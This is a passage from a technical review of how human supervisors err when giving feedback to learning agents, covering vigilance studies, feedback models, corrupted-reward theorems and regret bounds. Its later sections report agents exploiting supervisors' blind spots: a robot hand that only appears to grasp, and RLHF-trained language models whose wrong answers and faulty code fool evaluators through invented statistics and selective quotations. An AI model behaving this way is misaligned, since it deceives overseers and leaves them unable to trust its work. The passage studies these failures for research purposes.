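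A newer method varies how obvious the signal is and plots the detection rate against it. A stricter threshold shifts this curve sideways, lost sensitivity makes it less steep, and lapses of attention lower its top, because people who aren't looking miss even the obvious cases. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (McCarley and Yamani, 2021) compared the first and last parts of a visual task done by 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task* (Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley, 2021) repeated the comparison online and found decisive evidence for lapses and strong evidence for a stricter threshold, but very weak evidence for lost sensitivity. *Changes in Response Criterion and Lapse Rate*, which reanalysed data from 553 people on a different task, also favoured a stricter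 threshold and lapses, as did a preregistered replication, *Bias and Lapses Control Vigilance Decrement but Not Sensitivity, Again* (Inman, Sato and colleagues, 2023).

However, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations of the individual changes without feedback and by 0.40 with periodic feedback. The experiment estimated sensitivity from hits and false alarms, so lapses may account for part of the fall. The difference between the groups still suggests that telling supervisors how well they are doing reduces the decline, whatever its cause.

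A stricter threshold for objecting and more frequent lapses are better supported than a loss of sensitivity, which probably depends on the task. A stricter threshold isn't always due to tiredness. People may also object less because they find that faults are rarer than they expected.

### Praise, blame and inexperienced trainers

People who train agents also make errors unrelated to attention. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Participants could send her a reward between −1 and +1 at any time by moving a mouse, and attach it to an object such as a bowl. The software treated every reward as an evaluation of the current state of the kitchen.

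On average, 69.8% of the rewards were positive. Most participants gave more praise than blame even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement doesn't fully explain the imbalance. Some told the researchers they thought she would learn better from praise. They may also have stopped punishing her because she didn't visibly react.

Many participants also used rewards to suggest what Sophie should do next, although the instructions had said clearly that the messages were feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded an empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf, which made sense only as a hint to pick it up. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object she had used. Participants knew how to bake a cake but not how Sophie learned, and paying closer attention wouldn't have corrected that.

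Studies differ on whether trainers stop praising an agent once it seems to have learned a task. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, cites a 2006 paper by Isbell and others which found that trainers gave more positive than negative rewards and stopped giving positive ones when the agent appeared to have learned. Thomaz and colleagues expected a similar decline, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three-quarters of training and averaged 0.77 over whole sessions. Participants said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping. The agent, Sophie, seemed to them to improve in sudden jumps, so they may have had less reason to think she had finished learning.

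The two findings are compatible if trainers respond to what they believe about the agent. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that the nature of feedback can vary with the task and the trainer, and that instructions can change it. A drop in praise over an hour is therefore poor evidence of tiredness unless the agent's behaviour stayed the same.

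Changing the controls can help too. Cederborg and colleagues describe earlier work that gave trainers a separate button for encouragement. The trainers then used the feedback button less to encourage the agent, and the agent performed better.

There is less direct evidence that inexperienced people repeat the same mistakes in the same situations. Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a trainer who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. Their algorithm nevertheless treats each judgement as independent and assumes that people are right 70% of the time. Under those assumptions, three approvals of an action imply a 93% probability that it is good. If all three result from one person's misconception, they provide little more evidence than a single approval.

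Experience doesn't prevent errors either, as the *Q-OIL* supervisors' corrections showed.

### How to measure a supervisor

The most useful single measurement is the error rate in each kind of situation. Suppose one cup in ten is a glass mug, and the babysitter gets all of those wrong and everything else right. Her overall error rate is 10%, the same as that of a distracted expert who slips on one cup in ten. But one sentence of instruction can fix the babysitter's errors, while the expert needs fewer interruptions.

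Evaluators need to sample rare situations deliberately. If only 2% of the cups are glass mugs, a test with 200 cups will include about four. Evaluators can add more as seeded cases, with the right answers decided beforehand.

An answer key for judging supervisors' errors also has to include every acceptable action. Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated teacher for a Pac-Man game from one strategy that always won, so the teacher marked other winning moves as bad. Agents trained with feedback from 26 people averaged 462 points on one board, compared with 444 for agents trained by the simulated teacher and 426 for agents with no teacher. Using the simulated teacher as an answer key would have counted some of the people's good judgements as errors.

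Repeat consistency shows whether errors are random. The evaluator presents the same case twice, far enough apart that the supervisor doesn't recognise it. Cederborg and colleagues used mirror images of their game videos to compare two sets of instructions, and the same method would work here. If a supervisor chooses between two answers and makes independent random errors at rate e, the probability that her two judgements match is

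$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

At an error rate of 10%, the distracted expert would give the same answer twice for 82% of cups, while the babysitter would be perfectly consistent. High consistency combined with many errors is a sign of systematic error.

The formula also gives the expected agreement between two people who have the same error rate and err independently. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time should agree on 68% of cases, because they are both right on 64% and make the same mistake on 4%. But if both are wrong about the same 20% of cases, they agree on every case. Their accuracy is 80% either way, so it can't be determined from agreement alone.

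Agreement is even less informative when one answer is much more common. Two supervisors who each object to a random 5% of movements will agree 90.5% of the time without looking at the robot. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance and dividing by the most that could remain:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. These two supervisors would have a kappa of about 0, but two people who share a misconception could have a kappa of 1. Low agreement isn't necessarily a sign of error either. Two people comparing chatbot answers may disagree because one wants a short explanation and the other a thorough one.

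Evaluators should report the distribution of a supervisor's delays, because an average hides the late responses. A supervisor who always takes one second has the same mean as one who takes half a second nine times out of ten and 5.5 seconds the tenth time. If a glass takes two seconds to slip from a robot's grip, the second supervisor will be too late one time in ten. In the Psychomotor Vigilance Task, a standard test in which people stop a timer as soon as it appears, researchers report the slowest tenth of responses and the share that take at least half a second. For a robot's supervisor, the cut-off should depend on how quickly the robot's mistakes become irreversible. Evaluators must also count missing objections as omissions, or a supervisor who ignores every difficult case will appear fast.

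Evaluators should record the time since the supervisor's last break with all of these measurements. Otherwise they may average a good first 15 minutes with a poor second hour and report a result that is inaccurate for both periods.

### The objection to the noisy-choice model

Most methods for learning from human feedback don't use measurements like these. They assume that people choose the better option with some random noise. For two clips with total rewards R_A and R_B, the usual model is

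$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (R_A - R_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with an added number, β, for how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the clip with the higher reward. Researchers call this a Boltzmann model, after a formula in physics. The simplest version uses the same β for every person, situation and moment.

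Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, object that people are neither this rational nor this unbiased. They argue that a model of human feedback has to be personal, contextual and dynamic, allowing for differences in personality and knowledge, the setting in which someone gives feedback, and changes in their energy, motivation and understanding of the agent. Their position paper reports no new experiments, but the measurements above support much of its argument.

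Christiano and colleagues added a fixed chance of a random answer, which accounts for a distracted supervisor's slips on obvious pairs. It doesn't account for tiredness, because the chance stays the same throughout the session. It also doesn't account for the babysitter's mistake about glass mugs, which she makes every time. However low β is, the model gives her at most a 50% chance of being wrong about a given pair, so an algorithm that fits the model to her choices will infer that glass mugs belong on the upper shelf.

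The simple model remains popular because it makes learning tractable, as Lindner and El-Assady acknowledge. A more realistic model needs much more data. With ten supervisors, five kinds of cup and four periods in a session, researchers would have to estimate 200 error rates. Using thirty cases for each would require 6,000 judgements with known answers. Researchers could reduce this number by assuming that people share some tendencies, but they would need data from real people to know which ones. Lindner and El-Assady point out that B-Pref, a benchmark that simulates several kinds of irrational feedback, was not based on human data.

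More data of the same kind won't always be enough either. If the babysitter always prefers clips in which the glass mugs go on the upper shelf, her choices look the same as those of someone who wants them there. To find out that she is mistaken, somebody has to ask the household where the mugs belong.

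## How wrong feedback becomes wrong behaviour

An agent's error rate can be far below or far above its supervisor's. The distracted expert and the babysitter each misjudge one cup in ten. If the kitchen robot follows the majority of five ratings for each kind of cup, the expert's random slips give it less than a 1% chance of learning the wrong shelf for a given kind. The babysitter is consistently wrong about glass mugs, so the robot will keep putting them on the wrong shelf however many ratings the babysitter gives.

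Suppose a supervisor rates ten movements each time a robot delivers a cup to a shelf, and she judges nine of them correctly. From where she stands, the gripper seems to reach the shelf slightly before it does, so she always approves of letting go too early. The robot learns to let go too early and drops every cup, even though only 10% of her feedback is wrong.

The damage therefore depends on where the errors occur, whether they repeat, and what accuracy the learning algorithm assigns to the supervisor.

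### A model of imperfect feedback

Reinforcement learning researchers usually describe a task as a Markov decision process, which lists the states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the reward and the discount factor. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, add two feedback functions to this list and call the result an Imperfect Feedback MDP. F\*(s, a) is the correct feedback for taking action *a* in state *s*, meaning feedback that would lead the agent to the best policy for the reward. F(s, a) is the feedback the supervisor actually gives. A corruption function, Γ, turns one into the other:

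$$F(s,a) = \Gamma\big(F^*(s,a)\big)$$

Γ leaves a perfect supervisor's ratings unchanged, but for the babysitter it swaps praise and blame only for glass mugs. Γ has to depend on the state and action as well as the rating, although the formula shows it acting only on the rating. The paper's examples make this clear. In one, a teacher doesn't understand the joint limits of a robot arm. Her feedback is sound over most of the workspace, but near the limits she may praise an efficient-looking path that the arm cannot safely follow. Some earlier methods instead treated errors as equally likely everywhere, or as becoming more or less common over time.

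A fixed function of this kind describes systematic error. To describe the distracted expert, Γ would have to give different results for the same cup on different occasions.

The model also contains a reward function that is correct by assumption and can be very simple. In one of the paper's tasks, a robot arm had to grasp a cup, and it checked for success by testing whether its gripper had closed completely, which it could do only if no cup was in the way. A reward like this comes too rarely to teach the robot quickly, which is why feedback helps, but the robot can check the feedback against it. REPaIR, the paper's algorithm, uses the reward to decide which ratings to keep, reverse or discard.

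### How ratings become confidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, give an explicit rule for turning ratings into behaviour. Their algorithm, Advise, treats "right" and "wrong" as evidence about whether an action is the best one, not as a reward. It assumes that each label is correct with probability C, independently of the others. If an action has received *d* more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that it is good is

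$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{d}}{C^{d} + (1-C)^{d}}$$

This follows from Bayes' rule with even prior odds. Each "right" label multiplies the odds that the action is good by C/(1 − C), and each "wrong" label divides them by the same amount, so only the difference between the numbers of "right" and "wrong" labels matters.

Suppose the supervisor has approved an action twice and the agent assumes she is 90% accurate. Each approval multiplies the odds that the action is good by 9, so two approvals raise them from even to 81 to 1, and the agent is 98.8% sure. If she is really only 60% accurate, each approval should multiply the odds by 1.5, and the agent should be just 69% sure. It would need 11 more approvals than disapprovals to justify 98.8% confidence. If the action is good, a supervisor with 60% accuracy takes an average of 55 ratings to reach that lead. One with 90% accuracy needs a lead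 of only two, which takes between two and three ratings on average.

The agent also learns from its own experience, and Advise multiplies the probabilities from that experience by those from the feedback. Say the robot's experience gives an 80% chance that a mug belongs on the lower shelf and a 20% chance that it belongs on the upper one. The supervisor then mistakenly approves the upper shelf twice. If the robot assumes she is 90% accurate, it chooses the upper shelf with a probability of 95%. If it assumes she is 60% accurate, that probability is 36%, so it still favours the lower shelf.

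Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated supervisor whose errors were random. They measured its gain in reward over an agent that learned alone, as a share of the maximum possible. With perfect labels on every action, the gain was 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger. With perfect labels on only a tenth of the actions, it was still 0.21 and 0.16. When every action had a label but only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise did about as well as the agent that learned alone, with differences of −0.01 and 0.02. They gave Advise the labels' true accuracy in these tests, so it gave each poor label little weight.

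The choice of algorithm mattered too. In one Pac-Man test, the supervisor labelled half of the actions, with 80% accuracy. Advise gained 0.13 over the agent that learned alone. Action Biasing, which adds a bonus to approved actions, gained 0.25. Control Sharing, which sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone, lost 0.18 on average, though its results varied widely. The researchers had tuned the methods other than Advise for perfect feedback and did not retune them, so those methods might have done better with different settings.

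Griffith and colleagues also gave Advise wrong estimates of the feedback's accuracy. When the true accuracy was 80%, an estimate of 55% made the feedback almost useless because the agent gave it so little weight. An estimate of 100% made learning faster than the correct estimate did. They therefore recommend the closest overestimate available, but warn that overestimates can produce a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. This advice depends on the errors being random. If the agent gives a mistaken label too much weight, later labels tend to correct it, but not when the supervisor keeps making the same mistake.

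### Random and systematic errors under repetition

The paper argues that, with enough feedback, the agent will learn the best policy as long as C isn't exactly 0.5. This is true under its assumptions, which include that the person knows the right answer and that noise garbles some of her messages. Advise also assumes that errors are independent, as does Cederborg and colleagues' version of the method.

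The table shows how much depends on that assumption. In the middle column, each rating has an independent 60% chance of being right. In the right-hand column, a supervisor approves the same wrong action every time, and the agent cautiously assumes she is 60% accurate.

| Number of ratings | Chance that the majority is right, with independent errors | Agent's confidence in the wrong action, with a repeated error |
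|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 88% |
| 11 | 75% | 98.9% |
| 25 | 85% | 99.996% |

Assuming the supervisor has low accuracy only delays the damage from a repeated error. By the 25th rating, the cautious agent has counted one misconception as 25 pieces of evidence, and it is more certain of the wrong action than an agent that assumed 90% accuracy would be after four ratings.

Asking more people helps only if they make different mistakes. If 25 raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right on 85% of questions. If they all share the same wrong beliefs about 40% of the questions, the majority is right on 60%, the same as any one rater. Real groups usually fall somewhere between these two results, and the raters' average accuracy doesn't determine where.

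### When no agent can recover the true reward

In the grasping task, the robot could check its ratings against the gripper. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what an agent can do when the reward signal itself may be wrong. They proved that, without further information, no agent can be relied on to do well. The proof has three main premises:

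1. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and the agent should collect as much of it as possible.
2. The agent never sees the true reward. It sees an observed reward, which a corruption function produces from the state and the true reward.
3. Any set of true rewards is possible, and so is any corruption function.

Regret is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knew from the start which situation it was in. The theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest regret any agent could suffer.

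Everitt and colleagues prove this by pairing each possible world with a mirror image. If a state has a true reward of 0.9 in the first world, it has 0.1 in the second, and the corruption function changes so that the observed rewards are identical. The agent receives the same observations in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and the more true reward it gains in one, the less it gains in the other.

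Suppose a robot puts away 100 mugs and receives praise whenever it uses the upper shelf. The praise could be accurate, meaning the mugs belong there, or always wrong, meaning they belong on the lower shelf. A robot that puts 90 mugs on the upper shelf makes 10 mistakes in the first case and 90 in the second. No strategy can guarantee fewer than 50 mistakes on average, and tossing a coin for each mug would average 50 in either case.

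The result depends mainly on the third premise. If any corruption is possible, the observed reward has no necessary connection with the true one, and Everitt and colleagues call the result unsurprising. It is useful because it shows that every method for learning from fallible supervisors has to assume something about their errors. Advise, for example, assumes that all supervisors have the same known accuracy.

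Limiting the number of errors isn't always enough, however. In a second theorem, Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, can reach any state and stay there as long as it likes, and can count on finding plenty of good ones. They still construct cases in which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent does almost as badly as possible, as does a more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If 100 states might be corrupt and only two are, both agents can lose 99% of the available reward. After exploring, each agent settles in the state that looks best to it. That state can be a corrupt one with the lowest true reward of all, while the best state looks the worst.

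This too is a worst case, and it arises because the agents commit to a single state. The paper also considers quantilisation, in which an agent chooses at random among many promising options. If an agent picked at random from 50 states that looked good, and at most two were corrupt, it would pick a corrupt one at most 4% of the time. But it would give up some reward whenever the best-looking state really was the best.

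### Information that escapes the impossibility result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in that state. If a robot's reward sensor fails in the shower and reports the maximum reward, the robot cannot discover the error from what it observes elsewhere. Everitt and colleagues show that this problem can become solvable with what they call decoupled feedback, where the agent can also learn about a state's reward from other states.

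"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time if it can observe each state either from a state known to be safe, such as a laboratory where engineers have checked the equipment, or from more than 2q different states, where q is the largest number of states that could be corrupt. If at most one state is corrupt, observing from three is enough, because at least two of them will give the true reward.

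For the kitchen robot, this could mean three cameras, at most one of which has steamed up. But extra cameras don't correct the babysitter's mistake. If she watches all three feeds, she will still call the glass mug a glass, and the three ratings will agree. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that an agent cannot distinguish uncorrupted feedback from feedback that is all corrupt in a consistent way. They developed the result for faulty sensors and suggest that irrational people and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions.

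In the babysitter's case, the robot needs information that doesn't depend on her beliefs, such as the household's own answer or a description of the kind of mistake she makes. A correct task reward, like the closed gripper, would also work if it covers the mistake. A gripper sensor can show that the robot is holding a mug, but not that the mug is on the right shelf.

### Wrong models of the supervisor

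Algorithms can also learn from what a supervisor does when she takes over the arm. They infer the reward that would make her actions most likely, which requires a model of how people act on their goals. This is usually the noisy-choice model, applied to actions instead of clips. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much less accurate the inferred reward becomes when that model is slightly wrong.

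In the worst case, a small error in the model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, one can prove that there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, in every state and for every possible reward, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error exceeds half of its largest possible value.

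In a simplified version of their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter determines whether she prefers small numbers or large ones. She behaves as the model predicts unless her parameter is below 0.001, which means she strongly prefers small numbers. In that case, she is a billion times more likely than predicted to choose a number in a tiny interval around 0.8. The interval can be so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly changes. A robot that sees her choose 0.8 concludes that she prefers large numbers, although the choice is evidence that she strongly prefers small ones.

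People are unlikely to have quirks that happen to coincide with the actions in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that rule such cases out, and found one called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes steadily in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition,

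$$\text{expected squared reward error} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average model error}$$

The model error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the person's real ones, averaged over the states she visits. The constant c measures how strongly the condition holds. Halving the model error halves the limit on the reward error, but the limit may be too loose to be useful if c is small. The condition can also fail, as it does in a simple navigation task in the paper.

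In tests with simulated people, small errors in the model of the person went with small errors in the inferred reward, which supported the more hopeful result. This held for people who overestimated their control over a character that moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time, people who cared too much about immediate rewards, and people who were still learning to land a simulated spacecraft.

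Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten real people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled landings and treated it as the true human policy. They blended this imitation with a near-optimal policy in different proportions to produce human models of varying accuracy, and the inferred reward improved as the model came closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the test covered only blends of these two policies, and a researcher's model of human behaviour could be wrong in other ways.

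A small reward error doesn't guarantee good behaviour either. Hong and colleagues explain that they measured errors in the reward because some environments can greatly magnify a slight difference between the true reward and the learned one. For example, if the robot slightly undervalues keeping a glass upright, the error may make no difference on a wide shelf but lead to broken glasses on a narrow one.

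### When irrational behaviour is informative

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found more damage from a wrong model and an unexpected benefit from a correct one. They simulated people because researchers cannot assign a bias to a real person or observe that person's true reward. The simulated biases included short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. An algorithm then used each simulated person's behaviour to estimate how likely each possible reward was.

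When the algorithm treated people's systematic biases as random noise, it could do worse than if it had learned nothing from them, giving the true reward a lower probability after observing them than before. When the algorithm was given roughly the type of bias a person had, but not its exact strength, it did better than when it assumed random noise.

When the learner modelled their biases correctly, some biased people revealed more about their goals than perfectly rational people did. In one driving example, a rational driver merges and stays in lane whether she prefers a high speed or a low one, so the learner can't tell which she prefers from her behaviour. A short-sighted driver stays in lane if she prefers a low speed but mistakenly starts to pass on the right if she prefers a high one, so the learner can infer her preference. In randomly generated tasks, all but one type of bias had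 at least one setting that was more informative than rationality, given enough data.

The babysitter's feedback contains information in the same way. If the robot has a model of how she confuses glass mugs with glasses, the robot can reverse her ratings for glass mugs without losing information. A supervisor known to be always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, but one who guesses provides no information. Systematic errors can therefore leave the information intact, though the robot needs the right model of the errors to use it. Random errors destroy information, and the robot needs repeated ratings to make up for the loss.

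### What recent regret bounds guarantee

Theorists have also bounded how much an agent loses while it learns from imperfect comparisons. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) analyses an agent that makes K attempts at a task. After each attempt, M sources, which may be people or programs, compare it with one made by a fixed reference policy. Each source's probability of preferring the agent's attempt may differ from an ideal judge's, but for each source these differences can add up to at most ω over all K attempts.

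Regret here measures how much less often the ideal judge prefers the agent's attempts than she would prefer those of the best policy, summed over all attempts. When the agent already knows how its actions affect the world, the paper's algorithm has a regret that grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{K/M} + \omega$$

apart from factors for the complexity of the task and slowly growing terms. Shi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do fundamentally better in the worst case.

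The first term comes from random disagreement and shrinks as sources are added. With 10,000 attempts, it is 100 for one source, 20 for 25 sources and 10 for 100 sources. The second term comes from bias and doesn't change with the number of sources. If ω is 100, going from one source to 25 reduces the total from 200 to 120, and adding another 75 reduces it only to 110. These figures show how the bound changes, but they leave out the other factors, so they are not estimates of how many mistakes a robot would make.

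Ignoring the bias can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which an algorithm that pools the labels and treats them as unbiased has a regret of around ω√K. With K = 10,000 attempts and ω = 10, that is around 1,000, whereas the bound for their algorithm with 25 sources is 30. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons for which its estimates are still very uncertain, because a biased label has the most influence there.

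The guarantee is useful only if the bias becomes negligible on average. Suppose one comparison in ten depends on a glass mug, and in those comparisons the babysitter prefers the wrong clip 90% of the time, whereas an ideal judge would do so 10% of the time. Her probability of preferring the wrong clip is off by 0.8 on a tenth of the comparisons, so ω is 800 after 10,000 attempts and 8,000 after 100,000. The bound grows as fast as the number of attempts, so the robot could keep making the same mistake forever without exceeding it.

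The guarantee also assumes that the sources' labels are independent once the two attempts are fixed. The algorithm must be given the formula that links rewards to choices, such as the Bradley-Terry model, and an upper limit on ω. If the true value of ω is above that limit, the guarantee may fail completely. When the agent also has to learn how the world works, the regret includes a further term that more sources cannot reduce, because extra labels on the same attempts give no new information about how the world works.

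*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an agent judged on its worst outcomes instead of its average. The measure is conditional value-at-risk, the average result in the worst fraction α of attempts. Each attempt has one comparison, and an adversary who sees the honest answer may reverse a limited number of these comparisons. The reversals are in addition to the ordinary noise that the model already allows for.

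Wrong labels matter more when a robot is judged by its worst attempts. Suppose a robot breaks a glass in 1% of attempts and succeeds in the rest. Its success rate is 99% overall but 80% in the worst 5% of attempts. If bad feedback raises breakages to 2%, the overall rate falls by one percentage point, while the rate for the worst 5% falls by 20 points, to 60%. Ni and Lai's bound also grows as α, the share of worst attempts considered, gets smaller. The part that comes from reversed labels grows in proportion to 1/α, and the main part from ordinary noise grows in proportion to √(1/α). At an α of 5%, these factors are 20 and about 4.5.

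This guarantee requires an upper limit on the number of reversals, a known formula for choices, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Ni and Lai tested their algorithm on a small artificial task with 6,000 attempts and simulated feedback, with 20 labels (0.3%) reversed. Its regret was about half that of a similar algorithm that allowed for reversals but gave every comparison the same weight.

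A third algorithm, which made no allowance for reversed labels, sometimes had lower regret than the robust ones. However, in all ten trials with 80 reversals, the range it calculated for the true reward did not contain the true value. Its good results came without a valid guarantee, so they are no evidence that it would cope with a different set of wrong labels.

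## Agents that learn what their supervisor fails to notice

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the announcement of Christiano and colleagues' method, describes an early test of learning from comparisons in which people judged clips of a simulated robot hand trying to grasp an object. The robot learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

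An untrained gripper moves more or less at random and would rarely line up with the object in this way, so evaluators tested on its early clips would probably have seemed accurate. They misjudged the same few positions throughout training, and the policy moved towards those positions because it earned approval there.

### How training selects for undetected faults

Suppose the kitchen robot makes 40 faults in 100 deliveries before training. Thirty are easy to see, such as a mug on the wrong shelf, and the supervisor catches 90% of them. The other ten are hard to see, such as a glass chipped on the side facing away from her, and she catches 10% of them. She approves every delivery without a fault. If training removes each kind of fault in proportion to how often she catches it, three visible faults and nine hidden ones remain.

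Hidden faults can also become more common during training. Hovering in front of an object is easier than grasping it, so if the supervisor approves both equally, training does little to teach the agent to grasp. The last column of the table shows the results if the robot ends up with 37 hidden faults.

| Per 100 deliveries | Before training | After, if faults are only removed | After, if hidden faults also multiply |
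|---|---|---|---|
| Visible faults | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden faults | 10 | 9 | 37 |
| Sound deliveries | 60 | 88 | 60 |
| Deliveries she approves | 72 | 96 | 94 |
| Share of faults she misses | 30% | 70% | 84% |
| Share of her verdicts that are correct | 88% | 92% | 66% |

Her approval rate is almost the same in the last two columns, although one robot has improved a lot and the other not at all. The share of faults she misses more than doubles even when the robot gets better, because the faults that disappear are the ones she could catch. Her overall accuracy rises in that case because there are fewer faults, so an evaluator who reports only overall accuracy would conclude that she had become a better judge.

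### Judging answers and programs in three to ten minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured real people's errors before and after training a language model with RLHF. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the usual name for training language models on human judgements.

One task used reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY, about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens. The model had to choose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, then argue for its choice. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct answers. The other task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, and problems had 34 tests on average.

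The models learned from automatic stand-ins for human judges. For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the general one on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots' answers. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This resembled how people checked programs in a pilot study, where they wrote only 2.4 simple tests each on average. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two people and higher than the 0.49 between human verdicts and true correctness.

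Thirty-five readers and ten programmers then judged the results. The researchers hired the readers through the freelancing site Upwork, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. The programmers were computing or electronics students who knew Python. The researchers had already dismissed ten other recruits for each task, for reasons such as low accuracy, carelessness or cheating. Each task used 250 questions. Readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could write tests and run the code. The judges didn't know which model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct verdicts.

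| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts wrong, before | All verdicts wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

False approvals rose from 41.0% to 65.1% on QuALITY and from 29.6% to 47.9% on APPS, a relative increase of about 60% on both tasks. The paper's abstract gives these increases as 24.1% and 18.3%, which are percentage points. Overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely changed.

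The false-approval rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. The rise therefore came from wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from training having removed the easy questions. Because the reading task offered only two answers, both versions had picked the same wrong one, and only the argument had changed.

Wen and colleagues examined how training changed the models' outputs. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or included irrelevant quotations. After training, the arguments were more consistent and backed by invented statistics or selective quotations. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the reference tests, compared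 with 58.3% for the earlier model's program, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The evaluators tried just as hard after the model was trained. Programmers spent slightly longer on its work, 558 seconds against 540, and readers used their full three minutes both times. Most evaluators made more errors once the model was trained, between 71% and 90% of them depending on the reward. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and false approvals rose much less.

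### What the training models could see

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the original study's code and argues that its training set-up made misleading answers almost inevitable. The code cut each story off after 482 tokens, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument without the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it.

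A policy in this position can do little better than guess an answer and argue for it well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. Each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original study. When they kept the new model and prompts but went back to the shortened stories, accuracy hardly rose above chance but no longer fell as the reward increased, so the original pattern depended on more than the missing text.

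The programming task had a milder version of the problem. The software shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain the programming models, so they haven't shown how much this mattered.

In their exchange with Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers defended the limited information as part of the design, because human judges often can't check everything either. This is a fair description of many supervisors, but the paper had presented the pipeline as standard without mentioning these limits, so a reader would have assumed that the models could at least see the text they were arguing about.

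The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, and according to the critique the reported effects are probably much too large. The human measurements still stand, however. Experienced readers with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the model had trained against a judge that couldn't check its answers. The corrected run shows that the outcome can be quite different when the policy can find the right answer and the reward model can recognise it.

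Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would approve the 28% of answers that were still wrong. As in the kitchen example, people could approve a larger share of the wrong answers even though the model improved.

### Feedback from someone who sees only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a mathematical account of what an agent learns when its supervisor sees only partial observations of the state. The supervisor forms a belief about what probably happened, estimates how good that was, and compares clips using the noisy-choice model. The learning algorithm doesn't account for her partial view, so it treats her estimates as the true reward.

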